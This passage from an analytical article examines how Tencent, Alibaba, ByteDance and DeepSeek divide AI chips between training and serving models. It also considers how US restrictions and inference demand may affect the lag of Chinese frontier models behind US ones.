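Tencent's policy on renting out chips changed within a quarter. On the second-quarter call, management said Tencent could resell prepaid computing at a profit of more than 30% but would not. On the third-quarter call, it said Tencent was giving more capacity to model services and chip rental. Rental revenue had grown by over 30% from the previous quarter, and revenue from selling access to models had more than tripled. Tencent gave growth rates but no amounts, so it is unclear how many chips it moved to these services.

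卫夕指北 suggests that the change came about because investors wanted to see returns and because more efficient inference had left Tencent with spare capacity. Both reasons are the columnist's inferences, but a remark by James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, gives the second some support. He said on the call that the number of tokens a fixed stock of chips could produce had risen dramatically in recent months.

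Tencent rented out more chips in a period when it was also short of them for training. Timing partly explains this, since the quarter ended in September and the US rule on foreign data centres took effect in November. The rented chips may also have been of little use for training Hunyuan. If so, renting them out did not reduce Tencent's training capacity, and the choice was between renting them to outside customers and using them for its own inference.

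According to Yicai Global, Mitchell also said that a surprisingly small number of Chinese-made chips could now run inference very effectively for highly efficient models such as Hy4 flash. The remark doesn't cover everything Tencent serves, because WorkBuddy also runs the larger Hy4 and many models from other companies. Tencent did not give the number of chips or their share of its traffic, but Mitchell said domestic chips were producing far more tokens than the company had expected a year earlier.

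Tencent appears to spend much more on developing AI products than on serving them, judging by its accounts. In the third quarter, its new AI products, which include Hunyuan, Yuanbao and WorkBuddy, reduced adjusted operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan but gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing services) by only 2.1 billion. The other 13.1 billion went on research, marketing and administration, and 卫夕指北 thinks research took most of it.

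The cost of serving these products equals their revenue plus that 2.1 billion. WorkBuddy's revenue was running at over $500 million a year in November, or about 0.8 billion yuan a quarter, and had been growing quickly. Unless the other products earned much more, serving all of them cost around 3 billion yuan in the third quarter. MiniMax's accounts show a similar pattern and should be read with the same caution.

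Tencent has limited the computing its free products use. Lau said that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company hoped and that Tencent had cut spending on it sharply. Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat, runs on a small model, which saves Tencent from having to ration a better one later. When an analyst compared Xiaowei with Muse, a more capable assistant from Meta, Lau replied that Tencent had made Xiaowei weaker on purpose. Tencent plans to give all 1.4 billion WeChat users an adequate assistant and improve it as computing becomes more efficient. Even with all of them using it, Lau expected Xiaowei to cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had earlier in 2026.

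连 reports that, according to a person close to Tencent, the company had decided to close some loss-making businesses to free resources for buying chips in 2027. Tencent has not confirmed this.

### Alibaba

Wu introduced his two "factories" on an earnings call in May 2026, when asked about the return on Alibaba's AI spending. He compared the company to a manufacturer that has to build plants before it can sell more goods. One factory trains models and the other runs them, and both need AI data centres. Wu spoke Chinese, and the transcript published by the software company VectorShift gives the interpreter's English.

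Wu made the comparison to argue for spending money now. He didn't say that the two factories were separate buildings or used different chips, and he didn't give the size of either. On an earnings call in November 2025, an Alibaba executive described a more mixed fleet of servers (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Alibaba rented some to customers for training and others for inference, and used some itself for inference and for applications such as its maps and shopping apps. The executive said this variety was why Alibaba could not yet predict how much revenue each yuan of investment would bring in.

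Wu also said in May, according to the interpreter, that Alibaba's servers had no idle cards. GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026) reports that he said almost none were idle. GMT Eight's version is easier to believe, since any large fleet has some chips under repair or waiting for installation.

A reserved chip may still do little work, as with the poorly used Model Studio chips that Alibaba pooled through Aegaeon. Those chips were all assigned to a model, so Alibaba could have counted them as in use. Wu's claim probably means that customers or internal teams had taken every card. He said on the same call that many customers were still waiting for access to Alibaba's models, which supports this reading.

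Most of Alibaba's infrastructure served business customers in May, because they were more willing to pay than consumers. Over 60% of the computing capacity of chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, served outside customers such as internet companies, banks and developers of self-driving cars. These figures don't separate training from inference. Alibaba offers both on T-Head chips, and a car company might well use them to train a driving model.

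Alibaba's cloud revenue from AI products reached 17.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, and the company attributed the growth partly to AI laboratories that needed computing for both training and inference, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Some of the capacity Alibaba rents out therefore trains models that compete with Qwen.

#### Alibaba's order of priority

Alibaba has said on at least two earnings calls that its own models come first. In November 2025, management said its first priority was to keep improving its foundation models, the general-purpose models on which it builds its products. Running inference services efficiently came next, and Alibaba divided resources among customers according to their value. This order comes from a Chinese summary of the call in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

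In November 2026, Wu said Alibaba would give its flagship chips first to training large models, with its own models ahead of those of important partners (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年*). He also said that from 2027 most of Alibaba Cloud's new chips would come from T-Head, and that Alibaba would buy other Chinese chips to meet part of its internal demand for inference.

| Use | Chips | Priority |
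|---|---|---|
| Training Alibaba's own models | Flagship | First |
| Training important partners' models | Flagship | Second |
| Part of Alibaba's internal inference | Other companies' Chinese chips | Not stated |

This order allows almost any division of the fleet. If Alibaba had 100 flagship chips and needed 20 to train its next model, training could have first call on all 100 and still use only a fifth. The order matters most when the flagship chips run out, because inference and outside customers would then have to wait.

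Alibaba's cloud forecast is consistent with customers bearing much of the chip shortage. AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the earnings call, reports that cloud revenue grew 53% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but that management expects growth of 30–45% in the next fiscal year and 50% or more in 2028, when it should have more Chinese-made chips. Management also said it might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. It linked the uncertainty to new US export rules and did not say that training Qwen would take chips away from customers.

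According to the same summary, Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, which it had not claimed for Qwen 3.8 Max, and Model Studio already runs inference on domestic chips. The new statement doesn't specify whether T-Head chips handle the whole pretraining run or only part of the work. If they handle all of it, Alibaba can raise its training capacity by making more of its own chips, which neither Tencent nor DeepSeek can do.

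#### The forecast of shortage

Wu expects 2027 and 2028 to be the tightest years for computing in China. 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求* (2026) reports the same forecast as an especially severe shortage over the next two years. Alibaba made a similar forecast a year earlier, when it expected demand to exceed supply for two or three years, until the end of 2027 or 2028. It has since settled on the later date.

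Wu has reasons to stress scarcity, which lets Alibaba charge more and helps justify its spending. But he also said that domestic computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). If chips are arriving faster than planned and Wu still expects two tight years, Alibaba presumably expects demand to grow even faster.

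Higher prices make Alibaba's spending a poor guide to how many chips it is adding. Its capital spending rose 60% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to 50.5 billion yuan. Wu said in May that a new server cost more than twice as much as a year before. If that was still true in the third quarter and all the money went on servers, Alibaba bought about 20% fewer of them than a year earlier. Some of the money also went on general-purpose processors, which agents need to run programs and search files. Training clusters and counts of AI chips don't include these processors.

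The Alibaba division that develops Qwen and its applications made an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, three times the loss of a year earlier. Alibaba attributed this to higher investment in AI capabilities and the rising cost of inference for the Qwen consumer app, but didn't say how much each contributed. Spending on both training and inference was therefore rising, and neither was clearly growing at the other's expense.

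### ByteDance

ByteDance rents 60–70% of its computing capacity, according to an unnamed industry expert quoted by 连. The expert also put its capital spending for 2026 at about 450 billion yuan, the highest of the three hyperscalers. In May, the press reported that ByteDance planned to spend just over 200 billion yuan. These sources don't show whether the company more than doubled its plan as demand grew and prices rose, or whether the two figures cover different things.

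If the rented share is roughly right, ByteDance's chip purchases are weak evidence of how it divides its computing, because they leave out more than half of the total. The estimate does not separate capacity rented in China from capacity rented abroad, which matters because ByteDance has trained its latest models in Southeast Asia. If half of the rented capacity were abroad and subject to the US limit on remote access, ByteDance would risk losing 30–35% of all its computing.

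No public statement by ByteDance shows that Doubao and model training compete for the same chips. The company's rationing in 2026 shows only that it sometimes had too little serving capacity, which would also happen if it reserved separate chips for training. Its reported plan to buy 50,000 Iluvatar chips for Doubao and its training abroad suggest that it runs much of its training and serving on separate chips.

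A rough calculation shows how many chips inference and training might each need. If the Doubao models use 20 billion active parameters and 90% of their 180 trillion daily tokens come from the cache, serving the remaining 18 trillion would take 2 × 20 billion × 18 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23, FLOP a day. That would require about 84,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. Pretraining a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 90 days would take between 3,600 and 8,400 H800s, which are about as fast as H100s.

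On these assumptions, a run of that size would need 4–10% as many chips as Doubao's service. ByteDance could free up that many by making serving slightly more efficient, as long as some of its serving chips were suitable for training. The main constraint would then be how many training-capable chips it has in one place, not the total Doubao uses. The assumptions could easily be wrong by several times in either direction, because ByteDance doesn't publish its model sizes and video tokens may need quite different amounts of computing. It may also train much larger models than V4-Pro.

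Doubao competes with model training for ByteDance's money. The Doubao app earns almost nothing from its users, so ByteDance has to use money from the rest of its business to buy both the chips that serve them and the chips for training.

### DeepSeek

In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models entirely on H800 chips, according to DeepSeek figures reproduced by the cloud company Atlas Cloud. It used an average of 226.75 nodes, which are machines with eight chips each, and a peak of 278.

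| | Nodes | H800s | Chip-hours over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, if held all day | 278 | 2,224 | 53,376 |
| Average | 226.75 | 1,814 | 43,536 |
| Difference | 51.25 | 410 | 9,840 |

The published cost confirms the average. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and calculated a daily cost of $87,072, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) also gives. Dividing that cost by $2 gives 43,536 chip-hours, which matches the table.

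DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million H800-hours to train V3. At 43,536 H800-hours a day, serving took 64 days to use as much chip time. The training run took about 57 days on 2,048 chips, so the average serving fleet was nearly as large as the training cluster.

This doesn't mean that DeepSeek spent most of its computing on inference, because the 2.79 million hours leave out the experiments that came before the final run. If that run took a quarter of the computing that went into developing V3, serving would take 256 days to use as much computing as all of V3's development. The serving figures also cover only one day, about a month after R1 made DeepSeek famous, and traffic may have been higher or lower at other times.

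#### Switching chips at night

DeepSeek ran its inference service on all the nodes during the daytime peak, then moved some to research and training at night, when most users were away. It could do this because the H800 is good at both jobs. The service used the same number formats as training, including 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplication.

The switch freed at most 9,840 chip-hours a day, or 18% of the total, if all 278 nodes were available around the clock. At that rate, accumulating enough chip-hours to train another V3 would take 283 days. Hundreds of chips joining at night and leaving in the morning would also disrupt a large training run. The freed hours would be much more useful for experiments or reinforcement-learning rollouts.

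"All nodes" could mean every H800 that DeepSeek had or only those set aside for this service. If it means every H800, the company had just 2,224 of them and did no training on them at the busiest hours. The narrower meaning seems more likely, because DeepSeek was also developing new models. It would then have had a separate training cluster, and the inference share of its whole fleet would have been lower than the 82% for the nodes in the table.

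DeepSeek also offered discounts at night. These drew customers into the hours when it wanted chips for research, so the company was apparently willing to sell some of that time. At R1's full price, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, or about $13 per chip-hour. Actual revenue was lower because of the discounts, V3's lower price, and the free website and app. Still, a chip with enough paying customers brought in several times the $2 an hour it would cost to rent. DeepSeek therefore gave up much more revenue by using a chip for research at midday than at three in the morning, when it gave up almost none.

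By 2026 DeepSeek was using a more flexible version of this arrangement, an interruptible cluster, for V4's reinforcement learning. It still charges different peak and off-peak prices for V4.1 Flash, which suggests that demand still falls at some times of day. But it had to restrict long conversations in November 2026, so whatever it gained from quiet hours was not enough to meet peak demand.

### What decides where a chip goes

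The type of chip determines whether a company can choose between using it for training and for inference. DeepSeek could move H800s between the two every day. Tencent can use Chinese-made chips in place of Nvidia chips to serve its models, but it still expects to release its next Hunyuan model late. Alibaba's rule is to reserve its flagship chips for training, even where they would also be good at inference. A company that follows this rule will move older chips to inference as new ones arrive, so every purchase will expand its inference fleet, even when the new chips are bought for training.

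A company can switch chips from inference to training at quiet times of day only if the chips can do both and demand is uneven. Demand for a chatbot falls at night if most of its users are in one country. Agents can work through the night, and customers in other time zones are active during some of the quiet hours, so a service with many of either would have fewer spare chips for its researchers. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, training can use the quiet hours more easily.

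Revenue seems to affect which users get served more than it affects the split between training and inference. Alibaba gives most of its infrastructure to businesses because they pay. Tencent cut back Yuanbao, kept Xiaowei small and gave more capacity to services it could charge for. But Alibaba still puts its own models first, even though a model in training won't earn anything for months. On the November call, Wu gave a reason a company might do this, which is that customers can easily switch between applications that use the same model. Training protects future revenue, and a hyperscaler can fund it with profits from shopping or games while it waits for that revenue.

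Contracts limit how quickly a company can act on these preferences. A customer that rents a cluster from Alibaba keeps it until the contract ends, even if Alibaba would rather use the chips for something else. Alibaba's cloud customers paid more in advance in the third quarter of 2026, which helped its cash flow but presumably committed it to supplying them later. Customers decide what to run, so they may use the same cluster for training one month and inference the next.

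Contracts also bind the companies that rent capacity. Tencent said it was withdrawing from some prepaid computing contracts because of the recent changes, and expected to get prepayments back in some later quarters. ByteDance depends on suppliers for an estimated 60–70% of its capacity. A person in the computing business told 连 that Zhipu and Moonshot can't yet build their own clusters of 10,000 chips because they lack the kind of financial backing that DeepSeek gets from its parent hedge fund. Such labs can switch rented chips between training and serving during the lease, but they have to take the kind of chip on offer, and the owner may have promised the capacity to someone else when the lease runs out.

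## Effects on the pace of Chinese frontier models

Serving more users slows the training of new models only if it takes up chips that could have trained them.

Suppose a company has 100 units of chips with the computing power, chip-to-chip links and software needed for large training runs. It uses 60 units for inference and 40 for training. It then adds 80 units of chips that can only run inference, while inference demand rises from 60 units to 110. The new chips handle 80 of those units and the older chips handle 30, which leaves 70 units for training, up from 40. Inference's share of total capacity still rises, from 60% to 61%.

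The table gives the result for other levels of demand on the same 180 units.

| Inference demand | Units left for training | Inference share of units in use |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 110 | 70 | 61% |
| 140 | 40 | 78% |
| 180 | 0 | 100% |

Inference demand could rise from 60 units to 140 without leaving training fewer chips than at the start, though inference's share of the chips would rise to 78%. Beyond that point, each further unit of demand would take one from training. If the company had been unable to buy the 80 new units, demand of 110 would have exceeded its total supply of chips. It would have had to stop training and still leave some users unserved, or keep training and ration users more heavily.

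The number of H800s that an H20 frees depends on the work it takes over. Based on the earlier comparison of specifications, an H20 frees about 1.2 H800s if it takes over decode, but only about a seventh of one if it takes over prefill. Buying inference-only chips also hurts training if the money could have bought training chips instead, though in China it often could not.

In February 2025 DeepSeek served every request on H800s, so serving more users took up chips that could also train models, at least during the day. Tencent was less constrained in November 2026, since it could serve its most efficient models on a small number of Chinese chips. Alibaba and ByteDance don't publish how many training-capable chips they use for serving, so the effect on their training capacity is unclear. Anthropic has begun to release this kind of data in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development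 inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how it allocates compute.

### Training compute of Chinese and US models

The table compares estimates of the computation used to train leading models. The 2025 estimates come from Epoch AI, which labels each one "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The figures for V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 come from applying the 6ND rule to the developers' own parameter and token counts, and exclude post-training. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

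| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Certainty | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 139 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 145 |
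| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Calculated, pretraining only | – |
| LongCat-2.0 (China) | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Calculated, pretraining only | – |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (US) | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Stated by Anthropic | – |

On these figures, GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and over four times as much as Qwen3-Max. The second ratio is based on two speculative estimates and could be far off.

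Compute is also a poor predictor of the score. xAI's Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, but their scores were level. This may be partly because R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, while the tested version of Grok 3 probably did not.

At DeepSeek, at least, pretraining runs have grown even as a larger user base has required more inference. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining V3, released in December 2024, took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so V4-Pro took nearly three times as much 16 months later. The comparison doesn't cover experiments or reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could also have had fewer chips available for training at any one time if the larger run took longer to finish.

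### The lag in months

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

The index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models evaluated on different tests can be compared. The scores have wide margins of error, and a small change in score can move the lag by months. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, with a range of 144.5 to 148.8. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba released just over three months later scored 145.3, with a range of 141.9 to 148.4. Alibaba had caught up with o3 in just over three months if the two models were really equal, but not if the Qwen model was 1.5 points weaker, as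 the central estimates suggest.

A more recent comparison by Epoch AI is between models whose parameters anyone can download and closed models. From January 2026 until about May, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Because the best downloadable models are now mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, China's lag in that period was probably about four months, or less if a Chinese company had a stronger closed model.

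Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the top US and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to an AI-generated digest published by Caixin Global (2026). This gap is in test scores, and converting it into a lag in months would require knowing how fast the scores were rising.

None of these measures shows the gap widening by spring 2026, although several Chinese companies were already rationing their services. It is too early for the measures to show much, because a model released in April received most of its training compute in the months before, and some of it before the surge in agent use. Any harm from that surge would appear in models released from the second half of 2026 onwards.

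Public releases may also understate the gap. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the newest scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but no comparable data exist for them.

### Anthropic's disclosure about run size

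In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.

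This weakens any argument that China must fall behind because its training runs are small. V4-Pro's pretraining took about a tenth of 10^26 FLOP, and many of the Claude models used considerably less than that limit. Some of them may therefore have used only a few times as much compute as V4-Pro, particularly as the Claude figure includes post-training and V4-Pro's does not. backslashN (2026) similarly concludes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that arms-control proposals that monitor only very large clusters might miss dangerous models.

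"Most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so OpenAI or xAI may have needed larger runs for similar results.

A single training run of this size is also a small part of what a frontier laboratory spends. On H100s at 25% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours, or 52,000 chips for 90 days. That would cost about $180 million at the $1.60 per chip-hour in Tencent's cancelled lease, which is less than 2% of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The rest of that spending goes to serving customers, other training runs and the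 experiments that lead to better algorithms.

A shortage of training chips may harm experiments the most. Researchers have many ideas, and they train models to find out which ones work. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

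software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company's research compute falls by half and nothing else changes, its software progress slows by 27%. To compensate, it would need 76% more labour, which includes work done by AI as well as by people. The exponents in the formula behind these figures are assumptions, but any formula of this kind implies that better algorithms can't fully replace chips, because finding them takes chips.

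The evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli lowers that estimate to less than half, arguing that Anthropic would have increased its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. If Tadepalli is right, a Chinese lab that gives its researchers equally good coding agents but no more chips would speed up its research much less than Anthropic did.

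Unlike large final runs, many experiments fit on a few hundred chips, so a company in this position could run them on serving chips at night or on a foreign cluster small enough to need no US licence. However, small experiments can be misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help little or not at all in small runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory that can only test at the smaller scale might reject the idea.

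### Signs of slowing in late 2026

The clearest statement about the pace of releases comes from Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who told analysts on 18 November 2026 that the company might need longer to release the next version of Hunyuan. He called the US restrictions regrettable and said they had set back everyone in China, according to 卫夕指北, who also gives the dates of the year's releases. The last column is calculated from those dates.

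| Model | Released in 2026 | Time since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | Late April | – |
| Hy3 | July | Two to three months |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | One to two months |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 68 days |

Tencent says it releases a major version every two months on average, according to 凤凰网科技. Tencent counts a preview and the finished model as separate versions. A new generation took four months from one preview to the next. At that pace, the first version of Hy5 would come out in late December. Investors had expected it around the turn of the year.

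As of early December, the next Hunyuan model was not yet late. Tencent's management has forecast a delay, but the company released models quickly in 2026 even as its inference grew enormously. According to Tencent, Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public ranking of agents, when it came out. If serving WorkBuddy's users had taken many chips away from training, Hy4 would likely have shown the effects.

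A day before Tencent's call, 财新网, Caixin's Chinese website, reported more broadly that model updates were slowing while laboratories were short of compute. It said several companies were turning to application suites and harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, to keep growing. Its main example of the shortage was DeepSeek's new limits on long conversations and files, which restrict inference.

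The evidence on release dates is mixed. In August, TechNode reported that the time between new models was shrinking to between four and six weeks. Moonshot released an update of its 3-trillion-parameter model, with its first Pro version, in late October, about 100 days after Kimi K3. That is slower than the pace TechNode described, but larger models take longer to train, so a longer gap between releases does not necessarily mean that a company has fewer chips for training.

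### Inference demand and the rule on rented chips

The two signs of slowing probably have different causes. The US rule on foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain a slowdown that 财新网 reported on the 17th. Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers and the cancellation of Tencent's lease with Oracle came only about two weeks before that report, too late to have affected many of the models due by then. Inference demand, larger models and the older chip shortage are better explanations for any slowdown.

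Tencent's expected delay, by contrast, is mainly a result of the restrictions. Asked about the new rule, Lau said that training would suffer but that inference would not for now. 钛媒体 reports that he described both Tencent's rented capacity and its own as constrained. He didn't say that customers were taking chips from the Hunyuan team. However, Tencent had given more capacity to model services and chip rental in the previous quarter, and it has an obvious reason to blame Washington for a delay rather than its own choices.

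The earlier example shows why the two causes are hard to tell apart from outside. The first row shows the company with 180 units. In the second row, its inference demand rises by 40 units, and in the third, it loses 40 training-capable units it had rented abroad.

| | Training-capable units | Inference-only units | Inference demand | Left for training | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
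| Before | 100 | 80 | 110 | 70 | 61% |
| Demand rises by 40 | 100 | 80 | 150 | 30 | 83% |
| 40 rented units lost | 60 | 80 | 110 | 30 | 79% |

Training capacity falls by the same amount in both cases, and the inference share rises by about the same amount. The cases differ in the company's total capacity and the number of users it serves, so lost leases and token counts are better evidence of the cause than the inference share.

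DeepSeek kept its main training in China, so if its model releases also slow in 2027, the loss of foreign chips can't be the direct cause. It could still be an indirect one, because Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance now compete with DeepSeek for the same Chinese chips.

The causes also differ in how long they last. Losing rented chips reduces compute once. In the earlier illustration of national capacity, losing all the rented chips cut training compute by 60%. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company that lost 60% of its training compute would need about six months of better algorithms to make up the loss. By Greenblatt's formula, the same cut in research compute would slow its software progress by about a third, extending the recovery to about nine months. These figures assume that the company moves no chips from inference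 to training and learns nothing from anyone else's research, so they are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

If inference demand keeps growing faster than new inference chips and better serving software can add capacity, training will lose more computing capacity each quarter, and a single improvement in algorithms won't make up for it.

### Ways to progress with fewer training chips

Better algorithms are the best reason to think Chinese laboratories can keep up. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish their models' parameters and much of their methods, so a method that one Chinese laboratory develops can soon help the rest. US laboratories publish less, but a follower that knows something is possible has fewer ideas to test.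 钛媒体 reports that Lau said Tencent's computing efficiency was rising quickly every year in both training and inference, and that Tencent had already trained Hy4 very efficiently. However, a company that is already efficient may have fewer easy savings left.

Distillation lets a laboratory produce a good small model from a stronger one, as Tencent did with Hy4 flash. Much of the computation is inference. Suppose Hy4, with 49 billion active parameters, generates every token used to train flash, which has 12 billion. Generating a token takes 2 × 49 billion, or 98 billion, FLOP, and training on it takes 6 × 12 billion, or 72 billion. Inference chips can therefore do 58% of the computation. A company can also distil from a competitor's model if it can get enough answers from it. Either way it needs a stronger model to learn from, so distillation is better for staying close behind the leader than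 for overtaking it.

Reinforcement learning can also use inference chips, because it spends most of its time generating answers, a step called rollout. This helps training to the extent that those chips have spare capacity. In the example with 110 units of demand, users already occupy all 80 inference-only units. Moving ten units of rollout onto them would push ten units of user demand onto training-capable chips, so training would gain nothing. Training would gain if rollout ran at quiet hours or if the company bought ten more inference-only units. Buying more is realistic for Chinese companies, which can get such chips more easily than chips for pretraining. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, a fleet built for inference becomes more useful for making new models.

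The last argument is that revenue from inference pays for training. WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue, and some users spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens, according to 卫夕指北. Lau said that cheap models such as Hy4 flash attract customers and strong ones earn the money, which gives Tencent a commercial reason to keep training large models.

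So far, though, games and advertising pay for Tencent's Hunyuan models. Tencent's new AI products reduced its operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter, 10.5 billion in the second and 15.2 billion in the third. In November, WorkBuddy was bringing in revenue at a rate of only about 0.8 billion yuan a quarter, some of which may go to other model developers. Tencent's total research and development spending still rose by 42% in a year, to 32.4 billion yuan, while its marketing spending rose by only 6%.

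Revenue matters more for Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, which don't have a games business to support them as Tencent does. But money helps with training only if companies can buy or rent chips capable of it, and Tencent lost its lease on 100,000 chips even though it could afford them.

### What would widen or narrow the gap

The gap between Chinese and US frontier models could stay the same even if Chinese laboratories always had far less compute. If they had a tenth as much every year, and methods spread at a steady rate, they would reach each level of capability after roughly the same delay. Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on how fast compute for training and research grows on each side.

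Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. China's total AI computing capacity roughly tripled between June 2025 and July 2026. These figures suggest that the ratio of China's compute to that of the two American companies was fairly steady before the new US rule, but they compare spending with capacity, and the Chinese total includes many chips that can't train a large model.

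The gap would widen if Chinese training compute grew more slowly than that of US laboratories. This could happen if inference demand outgrew the supply of inference-only chips, if companies could not replace their rented capacity, or both. Suppose algorithms become six times as efficient each year in both countries, while training compute grows fourfold a year in the United States and twofold in China. Effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, would then grow 24-fold a year in the United States and 12-fold in China, and the Chinese lag would lengthen by about two and a half months every year. It would lengthen faster if the most valuable new methods worked only in very large training runs, or if US laboratories became better at keeping them secret.

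The gap will stay stable only if new Chinese chips and better serving software absorb the growth in inference, leaving existing training-capable chips free for training, and if companies replace the chips they can no longer rent abroad. 财新's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Lau expects US restrictions to slow AI but the domestic supply chain to catch up. If he is right, the gap might grow for a year or two and then stop. Alibaba's plan to train its next Qwen model on its own T-Head chips will be an early test.

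The gap would narrow if Chinese training compute grew faster than that of US laboratories, if Chinese companies made better use of the compute they have, or if US developers slowed down. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably still use under half of the world's AI compute. Their compute use has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on how quickly the industry can make chips and build data centres.

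US laboratories might also slow down on purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor the models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's data and said he was eager to work on shared measures. If such limits applied only in the United States, Chinese laboratories could catch up without more training compute. If US companies kept training but withheld their strongest models, the gap between public models would narrow while the gap between the laboratories' best models stayed the same.
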